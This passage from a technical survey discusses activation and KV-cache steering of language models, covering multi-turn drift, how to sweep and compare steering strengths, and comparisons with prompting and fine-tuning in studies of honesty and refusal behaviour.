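Other methods edit the cache deliberately. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) changes the stored keys and values once, after the model has processed the prompt, and doesn't edit later tokens. The paper argues that the effects of a residual-stream edit compound, because the edit acts on every new token and each new token also reads from earlier edited ones. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) edits only the values, also once, so the added computation doesn't grow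 with the length of the answer. The choice between keys and values can matter a great deal. In *Knowledge Packs* (2026), when a vector was added to the keys, only 27% of the model's programs were still valid code, probably because the model rotates each key according to its position in the text. Edits to the values worked, and the middle third of the layers produced the whole effect. Even a single edit can be too strong. At a strength of 3, a Qwen model's valid output fell to 20%.

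Herbster and colleagues tested longer conversations by having a second copy of the model play the user. They ran 20 five-turn conversations about concealed failures and 40 ten-turn conversations with someone in distress. All three methods maintained the target behaviour throughout. But with constant addition, coherence declined over the ten turns, and the model repeated its own sentences and phrases more than with either selective method. Mirror projection caused the least repetition and stayed close to the honest baseline in the honesty test.

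This is good evidence that selective edits degrade less over several turns. The cache may not be the cause, because a model also tends to continue repetitive text in its context. Recomputing the cache from the same text with the edit off would separate the two causes.

Long conversations also give a gate more chances to make a mistake. If a prompt gate has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm at each turn, it will fire by mistake at least once in 18% of ten-turn conversations. The effects can last beyond that turn because of the cache.

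### Choosing the strength

The usual way to choose α is to sweep it, which means running the same prompts at many strengths and plotting the target effect against drift. Comparing two methods at the same α can give the wrong answer. Take two invented edits:

| Strength | Edit A: effect | Edit A: drift | Edit B: effect | Edit B: drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| 2 | 20 | 3 | 40 | 5 |
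| 3 | 30 | 6 | 60 | 12 |

For a designer who needs an effect of 20, B is the better edit because it achieves that effect with a drift of 2, while A causes a drift of 3. A causes less drift than B at every strength only because its units of strength are smaller.

The units of strength can differ even within one paper. For Herbster and colleagues, a strength of 1 in constant addition moves an activation by the average distance between dishonest and honest answers. In target projection, the strength is the number of standard deviations beyond the honest average, so even a strength of 0 changes the model. They searched strengths up to 5 for constant addition and up to 36 for target projection. Comparing gated and ungated edits at equal strength can also mislead, because a gated edit can never move an activation further than the ungated one and so will look gentler even if its gate is useless.

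DSAS's developers avoid the problem by sweeping the strength from 0 to 10 and plotting whole curves. For any given level of toxicity, the gated edits kept more of the model's general ability. A single strength, as in Yu and colleagues' test of STR, can't support such a claim. With a full sweep, the designer can proceed as follows:

1. Discard every setting for which another has at least as much target effect and less drift.
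2. Among the rest, find the settings that reach the required effect, interpolating between strengths if necessary.
3. Choose the one with the least drift, and measure it again on new prompts.

The last step matters because the best score in a large sweep is partly luck. Eighty layers and five strengths give 400 settings, and the best of 400 noisy scores usually overstates how well that setting works. A gate's threshold is another setting to sweep. The best strength may also depend on how drift is measured, just as the best method depends on whether drift is measured with MMLU or the harmless neighbours.

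### Prompting and fine-tuning as alternatives

An edit is worth making only if a prompt or a little fine-tuning can't do the same job with less drift. Herbster and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 that favour the alternatives. In AxBench, a benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, prompting and fine-tuning outperformed methods that edit the model's internal representations. Rowan Wang and colleagues at Anthropic found that steering made models only slightly more honest and that fine-tuning did better.

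Herbster and colleagues' own results are more favourable to steering. On MASK, a test in which models face pressure to lie, target projection raised Llama's honesty score from 53.6% to 81.2%. This removes about 60% of the dishonest answers, compared with the 15% they quote from Wang and colleagues. They credit better training examples and a careful search for the layer. But in another of their comparisons, an unedited Llama with a system prompt asking for honesty scored 93 for honesty and 95 for coherence, better than any edit tested against the hostile prompt. A designer who controls the prompt should try prompting first. The case for an edit is stronger when someone else writes the prompt, or when a model has learned the bad behaviour in training.

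Lee and colleagues compared CAST with a prompt that told the model to answer only one kind of question and refuse the rest. CAST produced more of the intended refusals for most categories. In this comparison they measured only the rise in refusals, which is the target effect, and not what else either method changed.

AxBench comes closer to measuring drift because it grades whether an answer expresses the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. Those grades can reveal damage to the steered answer, but not changes in other behaviours or on prompts whose answers should have stayed the same. Herbster and colleagues measured lost ability and repetition for their edits but didn't run a fine-tuned model through the same tests. PatchBench has the best measure of nearby harm, but it compares only activation edits. None of these studies matches a prompt, a fine-tuned model and an activation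 edit on target effect and then measures all three on the same preservation set, although KL divergence and cross-effects are as easy to compute for a prompt as for an edit.
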